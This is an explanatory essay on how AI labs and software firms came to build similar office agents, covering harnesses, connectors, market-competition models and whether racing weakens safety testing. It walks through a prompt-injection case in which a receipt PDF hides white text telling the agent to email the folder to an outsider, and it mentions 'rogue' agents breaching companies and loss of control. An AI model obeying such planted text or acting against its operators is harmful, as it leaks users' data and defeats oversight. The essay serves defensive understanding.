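# Why AI developers and software firms are building the same product, and what that does to safety practice

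## The product these firms now share

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a person's goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a folder of files or an email account. During 2025 and 2026, agents for office work became the common product of companies that had started in very different businesses. Some are model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train their own leading general-purpose models. Others are software firms, which began with applications or platforms (word processors, sales databases, workplace chat) and often build their agents on another firm's model. Product convergence means that firms with different origins move towards selling close substitutes. The Information, a technology news site, described a "superagent race" that pits OpenAI and Anthropic against Microsoft and Salesforce.

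These agents read private documents and act inside other people's systems, so it matters how their makers treat safety as they compete. Some people expect competition to weaken safeguards, while others expect it to strengthen them because customers want an agent they can trust. Another concern is that products that share parts can fail together.

### From a folder of receipts to a report

Suppose a small business wants an expense report from a folder of photographed receipts. Anthropic gave this example when it released Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Code-like for general computing* (2026). The user picks the folder and types the goal in a sentence. The harness, the software around the model, then assembles the context: the goal, any standing instructions, a list of available tools and the file names.

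The model takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot open a file by itself, so it replies with a tool call, a short structured request such as "open receipt 14". The harness carries out the request and adds the result, in this case the photograph, to the context. The model runs again on the longer context and makes its next request, perhaps to enter the date, supplier and amount in a spreadsheet. This repeats until the model replies with a closing message instead of a tool call. The user then finds a report in the folder.

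Web tasks work the same way. OpenAI's 2025 ChatGPT agent could open a page, download a file, run a command on it and check the output before choosing its next step, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reported. Huxiu's *AI办公给互联网巨头出了道难题* (2026), an analysis of the Chinese market, estimates that long jobs take dozens of model calls and sometimes more than a hundred. Over that many steps the context fills up, and the harness has to condense earlier steps and recover from failures. OpenAI now rents out its harness as well. Its Agents API, which entered public beta on 10 September 2026, gives outside developers a "managed Codex harness", according to *வெளியீட்டு குறிப்புகள்* (2026), the Tamil edition of OpenAI's release notes.

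Every action passes through the harness, so it is also a natural place for controls. One such control is the permission prompt, a request for the user's approval before the harness carries out a tool call. Anthropic promised in its launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), that Claude would ask before "any significant actions" and would see only the folders and connections that the user had opened to it. Another control is the sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. OpenAI's Dots, agents that keep running between conversations, each have their own cloud computer, according to the company's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The newsletter AI Central reported that the user's machine stays separate unless the user connects it.

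Suppose one of the receipts is a PDF from a stranger that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the whole folder to an outside address. The harness adds that line to the rest of the context, and the model can't reliably distinguish it from the user's instructions. This is called prompt injection, in which content that an agent reads contains hidden instructions, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Anthropic warned Cowork's first users about it and called agent safety "still an active area of development in the industry". A permission prompt would let the user stop the email, provided they read the prompt. A sandbox without network access would prevent the agent from sending it.

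### Who arrived, and from where

Anthropic arrived at this product through programming. By 20 October 2025, its coding agent, Claude Code, had spread from the command line to the browser, and its user base had grown tenfold since May, according to Banker's *Claude Code вече генерира над 500 млн. долара годишно за Anthropic* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison had been calling Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool, and he repeated the description in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (2026), on the day Cowork appeared. Cowork used the same foundations as Claude Code but had a simpler interface.

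OpenAI took a similar approach with its coding agent, Codex. It first used Codex to power shared agents for teams (*Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, 2026), and then to power ChatGPT Work, an agent for any office task. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), more than 5 million people were using Codex each week when ChatGPT Work launched, and more than 1 million were using it for something other than software development.

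In September 2025, Microsoft added an "Agent Mode" that ran on Anthropic's models to Excel and Word, according to iTnews' *Anthropic launches Claude 4.5, touts better abilities, targets business customers*. Its later Copilot Cowork takes on whole tasks. Salesforce, whose business is customer databases, opened its platform to outside agents under the name AIforce, so users no longer need the screens they had learned to navigate. Amazon's cloud division instead started with an AI assistant for companies, Quick, and added a word processor, a spreadsheet and a slide editor, according to TechRadar's *AWS launches its rival office software to topple Microsoft and Google* (2026).

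In China, the large internet companies built their agents around their workplace chat platforms. Huxiu traced these products to a craze in early 2026 for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that could operate a person's computer but took some technical skill to install. Tencent's WorkBuddy removed most of the set-up and let people send jobs to their desktop from a phone through WeCom, its workplace chat platform. Alibaba and ByteDance tied their agents to their own platforms, DingTalk and Feishu. Economic Information Daily's *互联网巨头抢滩AI办公* (2026) independently gives the same launch dates for WorkBuddy and ByteDance's Doubao Work.

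Secondary accounts of these launches do not always match the companies' own pages. AI Central's *From Chatbot to Command Center* dates Cowork's general availability to January 2026, though Anthropic still labelled it a research preview on 10 February. Huxiu reports that Codex ended as a separate line in April, while OpenAI announced the merger of the Codex app on 9 July. The dates below for Copilot Cowork and AIforce come only from AI Central and are the least certain. The table also includes two later products. CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* covers Claude Duet, an always-on personal agent, and The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* lists Google's Gemini Spark among Duet's rivals. Information on Microsoft's November release comes from the company's own account, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026).

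| Firm | Starting point | Product | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI models | Claude Code in the browser | 20 October 2025 | Banker |
| Anthropic | AI models | Claude Cowork (research preview) | 12 January 2026; Windows version 10 February | Willison; Anthropic |
| Tencent | Messaging | WorkBuddy | March 2026 | Economic Information Daily |
| OpenAI | AI models | Workspace agents | 22 April 2026 | OpenAI |
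| Microsoft | Office software | Copilot Cowork (general availability) | June 2026 | AI Central |
| OpenAI | AI models | ChatGPT Work; Codex app joins the ChatGPT desktop app | 9 July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Alibaba | Commerce, workplace chat | Qwen office agent | 3 August 2026 | Huxiu |
| ByteDance | Social media, workplace chat | Doubao Work | 25 August 2026 | Economic Information Daily |
| Salesforce | Customer databases | AIforce | 15 September 2026 | AI Central |
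| OpenAI | AI models | Dots | 29 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Google | Search, office software, AI models | Gemini Spark | On offer by October 2026 | The Indian Express |
| Anthropic | AI models | Claude Duet (waitlisted preview) | 21 October 2026 | CNA |
| Microsoft | Office software | Chat and Cowork joined in one "Home"; Autopilot for early-access customers | 17 November 2026 | Spataro |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | Quick Docs, Sheets and Slides | Late November 2026; previews from December | TechRadar |

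While these firms were entering each other's markets, they were also merging their own products. Huxiu reported that Anthropic merged Cowork and its chat product into a single Claude on 17 September. Tencent merged a second agent, QClaw, into WorkBuddy in July, and Alibaba combined three agent products into one. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), OpenAI has begun to retire custom GPTs, the tailored chatbots it once encouraged customers to build, and now steers companies towards plugins.

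The autumn releases brought the products of AI developers and office-software makers closest together. OpenAI added shared documents to ChatGPT on 29 September, and on 16 October it added a slide editor that lets several colleagues work on the same deck at once. A month later Microsoft made its Office applications available inside Copilot. Although OpenAI had started with an agent and Microsoft with an office suite, a customer choosing between their products would see many of the same buttons.

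### What the products have in common

The user states a goal and gets back an artefact such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a working web page. The newsletter AI Central found this structure in ChatGPT Work, Claude Cowork and Copilot Cowork, and said the three companies had reached it independently. But it also reported that Copilot Cowork ran on two of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, so at least part of the resemblance came from technology Microsoft had bought.

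It is debatable how finished the agents' work is. Anthropic and OpenAI released tools for managing teams of agents on the same day in February 2026. Ars Technica's *AI companies want you to stop chatting with bots* (2026) noted that no independent evaluation had yet confirmed that such tools reliably beat one developer working alone. Huxiu reported that reviewers who compared the Chinese agents later that year found slides with the wrong product pictures and figures that did not belong to the product shown, and that errors became more likely as the number of steps grew.

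All the main products reach other software through connectors, standard links that let an agent read from an application or act in it. OpenAI's Dots can use more than 4,000 applications and Claude Duet more than 6,000. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which a program describes its functions so that an agent can call them. Shared formats let one firm's agent work inside a competitor's. Adobe's agent for marketing staff, which uses MCP and a second standard, Agent2Agent, is available within ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, according to Gilbane's *Adobe integrates agentic CX Enterprise Coworker into AI platforms* (2026). The leading Chinese agents also connect to one another's chat platforms. Where no connector exists, an agent can click and type on the screen as a person would. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, complained in September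 that the industry had been "bottlenecked" by people writing connectors, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*.

The last two shared features are memory and scheduling. Memory carries facts and preferences from one task to the next, so the user doesn't have to explain the company's expense categories every month. Scheduling starts a task at a set time or after an event, such as a new message. ChatGPT Work can update a meeting agenda every week from new Slack messages, and Duet checks connected accounts every few hours, as Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* reported. A scheduled agent may work while nobody is watching, which makes a permission prompt less useful unless the agent stops and waits for an answer.

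### Where they still differ

OpenAI and Anthropic run their agents on their own models. Microsoft lets customers choose models from OpenAI or Anthropic, or leave the choice to an automatic router that weighs quality, speed and cost. Tencent offers its Hunyuan model alongside several from other Chinese developers. Alibaba briefly tried outside models in its office agent, then went back to its own. ByteDance has used only its own model, Doubao.

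The firms differ more in distribution. Microsoft's customers already keep their mail, meetings and documents in Microsoft 365, and Copilot can draw on them. By Spataro's count, the service gets 90 billion new emails a week. DingTalk had 171 million monthly users in June 2026, while WorkBuddy, then the largest Chinese office agent, had 6.6 million in July. Both figures come from the research firm QuestMobile, as reported by Huxiu. The agents still have far fewer users than the platforms that carry them. OpenAI has no office suite of comparable age, but it put ChatGPT Work into its desktop application on every plan, including the free one.

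Prices have not settled. Nolan's *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (2026) reported that Cowork launched on plans costing $100 or $200 a month. It reached the $20 plan four days later. Anthropic intends to include Duet in the $20 plan too, but individual subscribers need a plan of at least $100 for Dots. WorkBuddy gives away 500 credits a month and sells subscriptions from 70 to 999 yuan. Microsoft will charge for Autopilot by use but had not announced its rates as of November, according to Under30CEO's *Copilot for Business Becomes Microsoft's New Office Front Door*.

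The products also have different defaults for what an agent may do unasked. An idle Dot looks through connected applications for useful work, with read-only access, and its owner can sort actions into those it may take alone, those that need approval and those it may never take, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). Anthropic bars Duet from trading stocks or moving money between accounts even when the user agrees.

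### Product failures and severe harms

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm. The harms from these agents fall into two groups. Product failures are ordinary faults in a tool, such as deleting a folder, sending an invoice to the wrong client or leaking a password. They hurt the user or the user's customers, who often notice. Most of the warnings companies issue at launch are about product failures. Anthropic told Cowork users that Claude might misread an instruction and delete local files, and it acknowledged that Duet can misjudge what is urgent.

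Severe harms are large-scale misuse, such as help with a biological weapon or a wave of automated break-ins, and loss of control, in which an agent acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. The victims may have no connection to the product. To guard against such harms, OpenAI brought in outside biosecurity experts in 2025 and had biology professionals try to defeat ChatGPT agent's protections, The Decoder reported. In October 2026, The Indian Express listed among the obstacles to personal agents a growing concern about "rogue" systems that had breached companies and meddled with government websites. Severe harms and ordinary product failures can have the same causes. A prompt injection that leaks one firm's receipts is a product failure, but an attacker who plants the same instruction where thousands of agents will read it could be starting large-scale misuse.

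Model developers address severe harms mainly through two kinds of document. A safety framework is a published policy that lists the capabilities a developer considers dangerous and the tests and safeguards each one triggers. A system card describes the tests the developer ran on a particular model or product, the risks it found and the safeguards it applied. In both documents the company is describing itself, and the description can differ from its safety practice, meaning what it does to test, restrict, monitor and document its systems. Safety decisions can also be split between firms. When Microsoft sells an agent built on an Anthropic model, Anthropic's system card covers the model, but Microsoft decides which mailboxes the agent can open and when it has to ask for permission.

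## Why firms with different histories build the same product

Microsoft's office agent resembles Anthropic's partly because Microsoft licensed Anthropic's technology. That licence can't explain why OpenAI, Tencent and Salesforce moved towards the same product. Analysts and executives have proposed several other causes, and each leads to different expectations of the firms.

| Proposed cause | What to expect if it matters |
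|---|---|
| One harness suits many tasks | Coding agents turn into office agents, and firms fold separate products together |
| Office work is where the money is | Firms from every background enter the same paid market, some of them to defend it |
| Firms copy what seems to work | Launches and reorganisations bunch together after one product succeeds |
| Firms use the same suppliers and protocols | Products look most alike where they share parts |
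| Firms want records of real work | Firms put wide use ahead of early profit, and model developers keep the agent in their own hands |

### One harness for many tasks

Nicholas Charriere argues in *The Great Convergence* (2026) that one harness can serve many kinds of task, and that this leads model developers and makers of record-keeping software and communication platforms to build the same product. The same loop can fix a bug or fill in an expense report. To move from programming to accounting, a developer changes the tools, instructions and user interface but keeps the loop.

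Anthropic and OpenAI both built their office agents on top of their coding agents. ByteDance did something similar with TRAE Work, which began as a programming tool, took its present name in June 2026 and now covers research, writing and data analysis, according to Zheng Minfang's *办公级Agent三国杀一触即发* (2026).

No single group of firms started with everything an office agent needs. Model developers had the model and the harness, but their customers' files sat in other companies' software. Record-keeping firms such as Salesforce held the data and the rules on who may see it. Colleagues already used communication platforms to ask each other for work. Each group has been adding what it lacked. Alibaba tied its agent to DingTalk, which already holds a company's reporting lines, permissions and approval steps. Microsoft relies on Work IQ, software that picks out the relevant material from a customer's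 emails, files and meetings. Spataro, who has a commercial interest in the product, claims that this "sets Copilot apart".

If one harness suits every task, the separate products should have largely merged by the end of 2026. By mid-November much of that had happened. Microsoft had put chat and delegated tasks in one place and expected to release its coding tool to all customers within weeks. Business Today's *Microsoft data shows Claude struggling to catch up with Copilot in Office* reported that Anthropic had added spreadsheets, whiteboards and dashboards to Claude. But the merging was incomplete. In July Tencent still had Marvis, an agent that reaches into the operating system, and was testing another inside WeCom, while ByteDance kept TRAE Work alongside Doubao. Zheng describes this as internal "horse racing", in which a company lets its own teams compete because it doesn't yet know which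 version will win.

Cheap software development may have sped up this convergence. The software company Fin argues in *AI is a convergent force* that AI-written code is removing the barriers between categories of software, and points to a video in which Claude cloned Anthropic's flagship product in five and a half hours. A common harness and cheap code make it easy for a firm to enter a neighbour's market, but they don't give it a reason to do so.

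### The market for office work

One reason could be that selling access to a model is a poor business. Mission Cloud's *The Next Platform War*, a vendor's blog post, summarises this argument from the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Developers spend billions on a leading model, and competitors soon distil it by training a cheaper model to reproduce its abilities. The model becomes a commodity, and the profit goes to whoever owns the product around it. The argument is a prediction and comes without margin figures. A developer could still earn well if customers paid extra for the newest model in the months before rivals caught up.

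That period may be short. In *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI* (Kahn, 2026), Spataro says, "Every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill." He was promoting a product whose selling point is a choice of models, but his remark fits Thompson's view that no model stays ahead for long.

There is better evidence that customers will pay for AI office tools. Microsoft priced its top bundle of office software, Copilot and agent management at $99 per user per month, or nearly $1.2 million a year for a company with 1,000 staff. Economic Information Daily says the underlying reason China's internet companies entered the market is that employees and employers are both willing to pay for efficiency. It also cites an industry estimate that China has about 30 million monthly users of desktop office agents, with room for roughly twenty times as many.

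Firms that already held this market built the same product to protect their position. Microsoft's shares fell more than 14% between Cowork's debut in January and 9 March, when Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork. Kahn presents the announcement partly as an attempt to calm investors. Microsoft was plainly responding to a threat, though other factors may also have moved its share price. In China, Goldman Sachs downgraded Kingsoft Office, the maker of the WPS office suite, to "sell" in July, partly because rivals offered more attractive prices.

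The way companies buy software also makes the products more alike. A customer considering a stand-alone agent has to assess its security, set up permissions, go through procurement and retrain staff. An Alibaba Cloud salesperson quoted by Zheng said the company's agent was easier to sell once it was connected to DingTalk. The overlap now extends to software for supervising agents. The Information found that almost all the AI and software companies sell tools for building agents, and that they also compete to sell the application in which a customer manages agents from several vendors.

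### Two sellers on a street

Firms in the same market can sell different products, as makers of cheap and expensive shoes do. The economist Harold Hotelling gave a reason why rivals might still become alike. In *Stability in Competition* (1929), he imagined two sellers on a street with buyers spaced evenly along it.

In a simplified version, the street runs from 0 to 1 and both sellers charge the same fixed price, so everyone goes to the nearer one. With sellers at 0.25 and 0.75, the dividing point is 0.50 and each gets half the buyers. If the first seller moves to 0.65, the dividing point becomes 0.70 and that seller gets 70%. Buyers at the far left now have a longer walk, but they stay with the first seller because the other shop is farther still. The second seller can then move just left of 0.65 and get almost 65%. The two keep leapfrogging until both stand in the middle. Each again gets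 half the buyers, but the longest walk has doubled from 0.25 to 0.50.

A seller's position on the street can stand for any quality of a product, such as the sweetness of cider in Hotelling's example. He concluded that buyers face "an excessive sameness". For agents, one end of the street might be a command-line tool for programmers and the other a simple assistant inside a word processor. Anthropic started near the programmers' end and Microsoft near the word processor, and both have moved towards the middle.

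The 70% result depends on fixed prices. Hotelling let the sellers choose their prices and still expected them to crowd together. Fifty years later, *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that he had made a mistake. Suppose walking the whole street costs a buyer an amount c, with shorter walks costing proportionally less. For sellers at 0.65 and 0.75, Hotelling's formulas give prices of 1.13c and 0.87c. But a buyer standing at the first shop could walk to the second and pay 0.97c in total, so the first shop would sell nothing. When sellers are this close, a small price cut can win every buyer. No pair of prices is stable, because at least one seller would always gain by changing its own price. If the two sellers stand equally far from the centre, stable prices exist only when each is at least a quarter of the street away from it.

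D’Aspremont and colleagues then changed one assumption. They let the cost of a walk rise with the square of its length, so a walk twice as long costs four times as much. Stable prices now exist wherever the sellers stand. If the first seller is a distance a from the left end and the second is a distance b from the right end, the first seller's price is

p₁ = c(1 − a − b)(1 + (a − b)/3)

The term 1 − a − b is the gap between the shops. As the gap closes, the price falls towards zero. The sellers have no production costs in this model, so the first seller's profit is its price multiplied by its share of the buyers:

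| Positions of the two sellers | First seller's price | First seller's share | First seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.50c | 50% | 0.25c |
| 0.65 and 0.75 | 0.11c | 57% | 0.06c |
| 0 and 0.75 | 0.69c | 46% | 0.32c |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00c | 50% | 0.50c |

Moving to 0.65 still wins buyers, but it cuts the first seller's profit by about three-quarters. Moving the other way, to the end of the street, loses some buyers but raises its profit. The second seller has the same incentive, so the two sellers end up at opposite ends.

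Some of the competition in China resembles the crowded street. Duan Bing, an analyst at Nomura, told Economic Information Daily that the products are very similar and easy to switch between, which discourages users from paying. By the reasoning of d'Aspremont and colleagues, the firms should be making their products less alike, yet they have kept adding each other's features, possibly because they are not yet competing for a fixed number of buyers. Li Jingqiu, who designs Baidu's office agent, said the industry had not reached the stage of taking territory from one another. A firm that wants users now and profits later may also act more like a seller on the fixed-price street, who can gain only by winning more buyers.

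*Competition in Multi-characteristics Spaces* (Irmen and Thisse, 1996) seems to fit better, at least for corporate customers. In its model, products differ in several characteristics. When buyers care enough about one of them, firms move as far apart as they can on that characteristic and become alike on all the others. Prices need not fall, because the one big difference keeps the firms from competing directly. For office agents, that difference could be the platform where a company's data and employees already are. Business Today, citing The Information, reports that Claude's features inside Microsoft 365 have less than a tenth as many weekly users as Microsoft's paid Copilot. The figure comes from an employee with access to Microsoft's internal data, and it excludes people who use Claude in Anthropic's own app. Still, it suggests that a similar product can do much worse on another company's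 platform. Duan also expects companies to find switching expensive, even though individuals don't.

### Copying and dominant designs

Hotelling distinguished his effect from "fashion and imitation", which he thought also made products alike. Chinese firms gave a good example of imitation over less than three weeks in July 2026, when Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance each reorganised around a desktop agent. ByteDance merged Feishu's product team with the team behind Doubao, and moved Feishu's sales staff in with its cloud division. WorkBuddy had received 20.97 million desktop visits in June, more than the second- and third-placed office agents combined, and Zheng thinks its growth made it hard for the others to keep waiting.

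The essay *Is all software converging* argues more broadly that software firms are mostly copying each other, because investors expect them to adapt and a rival's interface costs almost nothing to reproduce. Its examples are the project tracker Linear, the design tool Figma and the note-taking app Notion, which turned to agents within weeks of one another and described the change in nearly identical language. The matching language suggests copying, but the timing is weaker evidence, because all three could have been responding to a better model that became available to them at the same time.

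A dominant design is a set of features that wins a market so thoroughly that competitors have to adopt it. The idea comes from William Abernathy and James Utterback, who studied innovation in manufacturing in the 1970s. Early in an industry's life, firms try many designs. Clark's *Interaction of design hierarchies* (1985) describes how this variety gives way to standardisation as particular approaches win out, production grows and buyers' requirements become clearer. Firms then put less effort into inventing new products and more into improving how they make the existing one, a shift that Murmann and Frenken (2006) call one of the central notions in this literature.

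Akiike (2013), in *Where is Abernathy and Utterback Model?*, points out that the model in the usually cited 1978 paper does not explicitly include dominant designs, and that the version researchers now use draws on three separate works. Researchers also disagree about what makes a design dominant, according to *Toward a Systematic Framework for Research on Dominant Designs* (2005), an earlier version of Murmann and Frenken's review. So calling the office agent a dominant design doesn't explain how it became one. Firms could have copied each other or responded to common demand.

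The idea is more useful for judging how far the process has gone. If the design had settled, firms would now be competing mainly on cost and reliability, and there are signs that they are. Li says that the cost of a task on Baidu's agent has fallen by 60–70% since its launch in late March, because simple questions now go to a lighter process. Microsoft's automatic router has a similar purpose. But in the autumn OpenAI and Anthropic were still introducing a new kind of product, the always-on agents Dots and Duet, so firms are still experimenting.

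### Shared suppliers and shared protocols

Microsoft built Copilot Cowork on Anthropic's technology, so AI Central's claim that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reached the same design independently is wrong for Microsoft. Spataro told Kahn that Copilot Cowork used Anthropic's Claude model and the same harness as Claude Cowork. He also credited Anthropic with showing "practically what it could look like". Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork*, a company announcement, says the product brings "the technology platform that powers Claude Cowork" into Copilot, with ready-made skills from both companies. Axios' *Microsoft launches AI tool that competes with Anthropic* (2026) noted that Microsoft took the name too.

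That leaves OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI can fairly claim to have developed its product independently, since it released a general agent in 2025, before Anthropic's Cowork existed, and built ChatGPT Work on its own coding agent. But ChatGPT Work appeared six months after Cowork, which gave OpenAI plenty of time to study it. We can't tell from the launch record how much of the resemblance comes from the two companies solving the same problem and how much from one watching the other.

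Microsoft used the same model and harness but made a different product. Claude Cowork ran on the user's own computer, while Copilot Cowork runs in the part of Microsoft's cloud that holds the customer's accounts and documents. Spataro said that not working locally was "a feature, not a bug", and argued that Anthropic's version raised security concerns when many employees used it. The risks also differ, since an agent that misreads an instruction on a laptop may delete local files, while one inside a company's cloud account may send the wrong email to a client.

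Shared protocols also make products more alike, though less strongly than a shared supplier does. Without a common format, connecting ten agents to 100 applications takes 1,000 separate connections. With the Model Context Protocol, each agent and each application supports the format once, which takes 110 implementations. Claude Cowork uses such connectors to reach Google Drive, Slack, DocuSign and Salesforce, according to VentureBeat. A rival that supports the protocol can reach the same applications with little extra work, so a long list of connections is no longer much of an advantage. Chen Chen, an analyst at the research firm Analysys, expects a Chinese standard for linking agents to have the same effect and to shift competition towards how well agents do the work.

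Firms adopt the protocol because they already want their agents to reach the same software. It doesn't require anyone to build an office agent. It probably made the products converge faster, but it seems unlikely to be the original cause.

### Records of how people work

Office agents can also supply their makers with training data. Models have learned mostly from internet text and conversations, which seldom show whether an answer solved anyone's problem. An agent that prepares a market report leaves a fuller record. The agent searches, reads PDFs and writes a draft, then the user reorganises the draft and adds material, and the agent revises it. This record, which researchers call a trajectory, shows how someone broke down the job, where the agent went wrong and what the user finally accepted.

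The best evidence that firms want these records comes from Tencent. According to Economic Information Daily, Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the company was investing in WorkBuddy mainly to spread the product quickly while collecting feedback to improve its models and its wider enterprise business. The evidence about other firms is weaker. The head of an AI platform company in Shanghai, whom Zheng does not name, said that model developers were paying high prices for data on long tasks and had approached the company for it.

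Another unnamed executive applied the same explanation to OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a joint company with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and other investors that would place engineers inside client businesses. A week later OpenAI set up its own deployment company with more than $4 billion. The executive believes OpenAI and Anthropic want to learn how their clients work, but offered no inside knowledge of either company. They may just want to sell more software, since large customers often need help installing it.

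The wish for data is strongest in a firm that trains its own model, because the records can improve the next version. A platform that offers other companies' models can still use what it learns to improve its harness, which Zheng expects to become its main advantage. So this motive helps explain the decisions of Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba more than Microsoft's decision to license an agent from Anthropic.

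### Why the cause matters for safety

Firms that imitate each other copy what they can see. Any competitor with an account can see a permission prompt or notice that one has been removed. Competitors mostly can't see how a firm tests for dangerous capabilities or monitors for misuse. Imitation could therefore spread safeguards against deleted files and leaked data while doing little about severe harms. It can also lead firms to rush, because they can easily see when rivals launch.

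When a software firm builds its product on another company's model, that company's decisions also affect the software firm's users. If Anthropic makes Claude better at resisting prompt injection, users of Copilot Cowork, which uses Claude, benefit too, and a weakness that Anthropic misses can also affect them. Someone who wants to make these agents safer would have to know which firm controls the part that needs to change.

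Firms that sell to the same customers build the protections those customers ask for. Companies worry about losing documents or paying the wrong supplier, and Microsoft charges $15 per user per month for Agent 365, which lets security staff monitor and restrict agents. Spataro told Kahn that agents are "as subject to phishing attacks as people are", a risk corporate buyers will recognise. Customers have less reason to pay for safeguards against severe harms, because the victims may be other people.

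Firms' desire for workflow data conflicts with one of the simplest safeguards, which is to give an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that sees only a folder of receipts can leak only receipts, but its developer also learns very little about how the rest of the customer's company works.

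## The case that rivalry over one product weakens safeguards

People who expect competition to weaken safeguards argue that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm it would prevent falls on people who never bought the product. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, treat this as a market failure, because the cost of developing a product leaves out some of the harm it does to society. They write that firms have the least reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace.

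The argument applies even to firms that are neither ignorant nor reckless. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes two teams that both understand how hard it is to make a powerful AI system safe. Each may still move resources from safety to capability because it fears losing, and so take risks that society would consider irresponsible.

Some of the 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) share this worry. One expected firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". Another read other experts' comments, concluded that quite severe scenarios can begin with cut corners and pressure to deploy, and changed their scores. These judgements don't establish how strong the pressure has to be before a firm gives in. An example with invented numbers shows what that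 depends on.

### A month of testing

Suppose two firms have each finished an office agent and can either ship it now or test it for another month. If one ships first, it earns 100 and the other earns 40. If they ship at the same time, they earn 70 each. The extra month of testing cuts the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 5%.

Shipping now earns a firm 30 more whatever its rival does. The firm gets 100 instead of 70 if the rival tests, and 70 instead of 40 if the rival also ships now. Testing lowers the chance of failure by 5 percentage points, so on average it saves the firm 5% of the cost of a failure. That saving exceeds 30 only if a failure would cost the firm more than 600.

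If a failure would cost the firm 400, its expected earnings after allowing for failure are:

| | Rival ships now | Rival tests |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ships now | 30 | 60 |
| Firm tests | 20 | 50 |

In both columns, the firm does better by shipping now, and the same is true for its rival. So both ship and each gets 30, although each would have got 50 if both had tested. Neither firm can reach 50 by testing alone, because a firm that tests while its rival ships gets only 20.

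Now suppose the first seller earns 80 and the second 60. The market is still worth 140, but a firm gains only 10 by shipping first, so testing is worthwhile if a failure would cost the firm more than 200. With a failure cost of 400, both firms now test. The pressure to skip testing depends on the gap between first and second place, so a large market with a small gap may create little pressure.

The calculation includes only the firm's own loss. If a failure would also cost outsiders 2,000, the extra month of testing would spare them an expected loss of 100, but the firm has no financial reason to count it. This matters less for product failures, since a customer whose files an agent deletes can cancel the contract or sue. The victims of a severe harm, however, may have no contract with the firm and no way to trace the harm to it.

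According to one respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, firms still have a reason to be careful because developers will want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the public and regulatory backlash that would follow. In the example, the prospect of a backlash raises the cost of failure, possibly past 600. But a backlash against office agents would hurt both sellers. If it cost them the same amount, half the benefit of one firm's testing would go to its rival.

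### What similar products change

Before 2025, a firm that made programming tools gained few customers when another firm's word processor was delayed by a month. Once both firms sell an office agent, a delay at one can bring sales to the other. Convergence therefore creates some of the rivalry that the argument depends on. It creates more if it increases the advantage of launching first, which is plausible when products are close substitutes, because a buyer who expects the second agent to do much the same as the first has little reason to wait for it.

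The gap also depends on how easily customers can switch later. If switching is expensive for companies, as Duan Bing expects, the firms that sell to them have more to gain from reaching the market first.

Other features of this market make the gap smaller. Quick copying gives the first seller less time alone in the market, and for a firm with Microsoft's customer base, distribution may matter more than launch order. We can't tell from the launch dates how much Anthropic earned from Cowork's six-month lead over ChatGPT Work, so we don't know whether the real market is closer to the 100–40 split or the 80–60 one.

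### Racing to the precipice

The two firms in the example can only test or not test. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weak team can improve its chances by dropping precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

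A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, suggests that a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster because coming first may not bring much advantage, or because the disaster may threaten an economy the firm depends on. A firm that could keep selling a similar office agent after losing the race would probably have a low e.

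Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all n teams choose the same safety level, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the winner's AI succeeds with probability s and the team values its own success e more than a rival's. The cut in safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

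s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. As n grows, each team is less likely to win without cutting safety, so it has less to lose by cutting it.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
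|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
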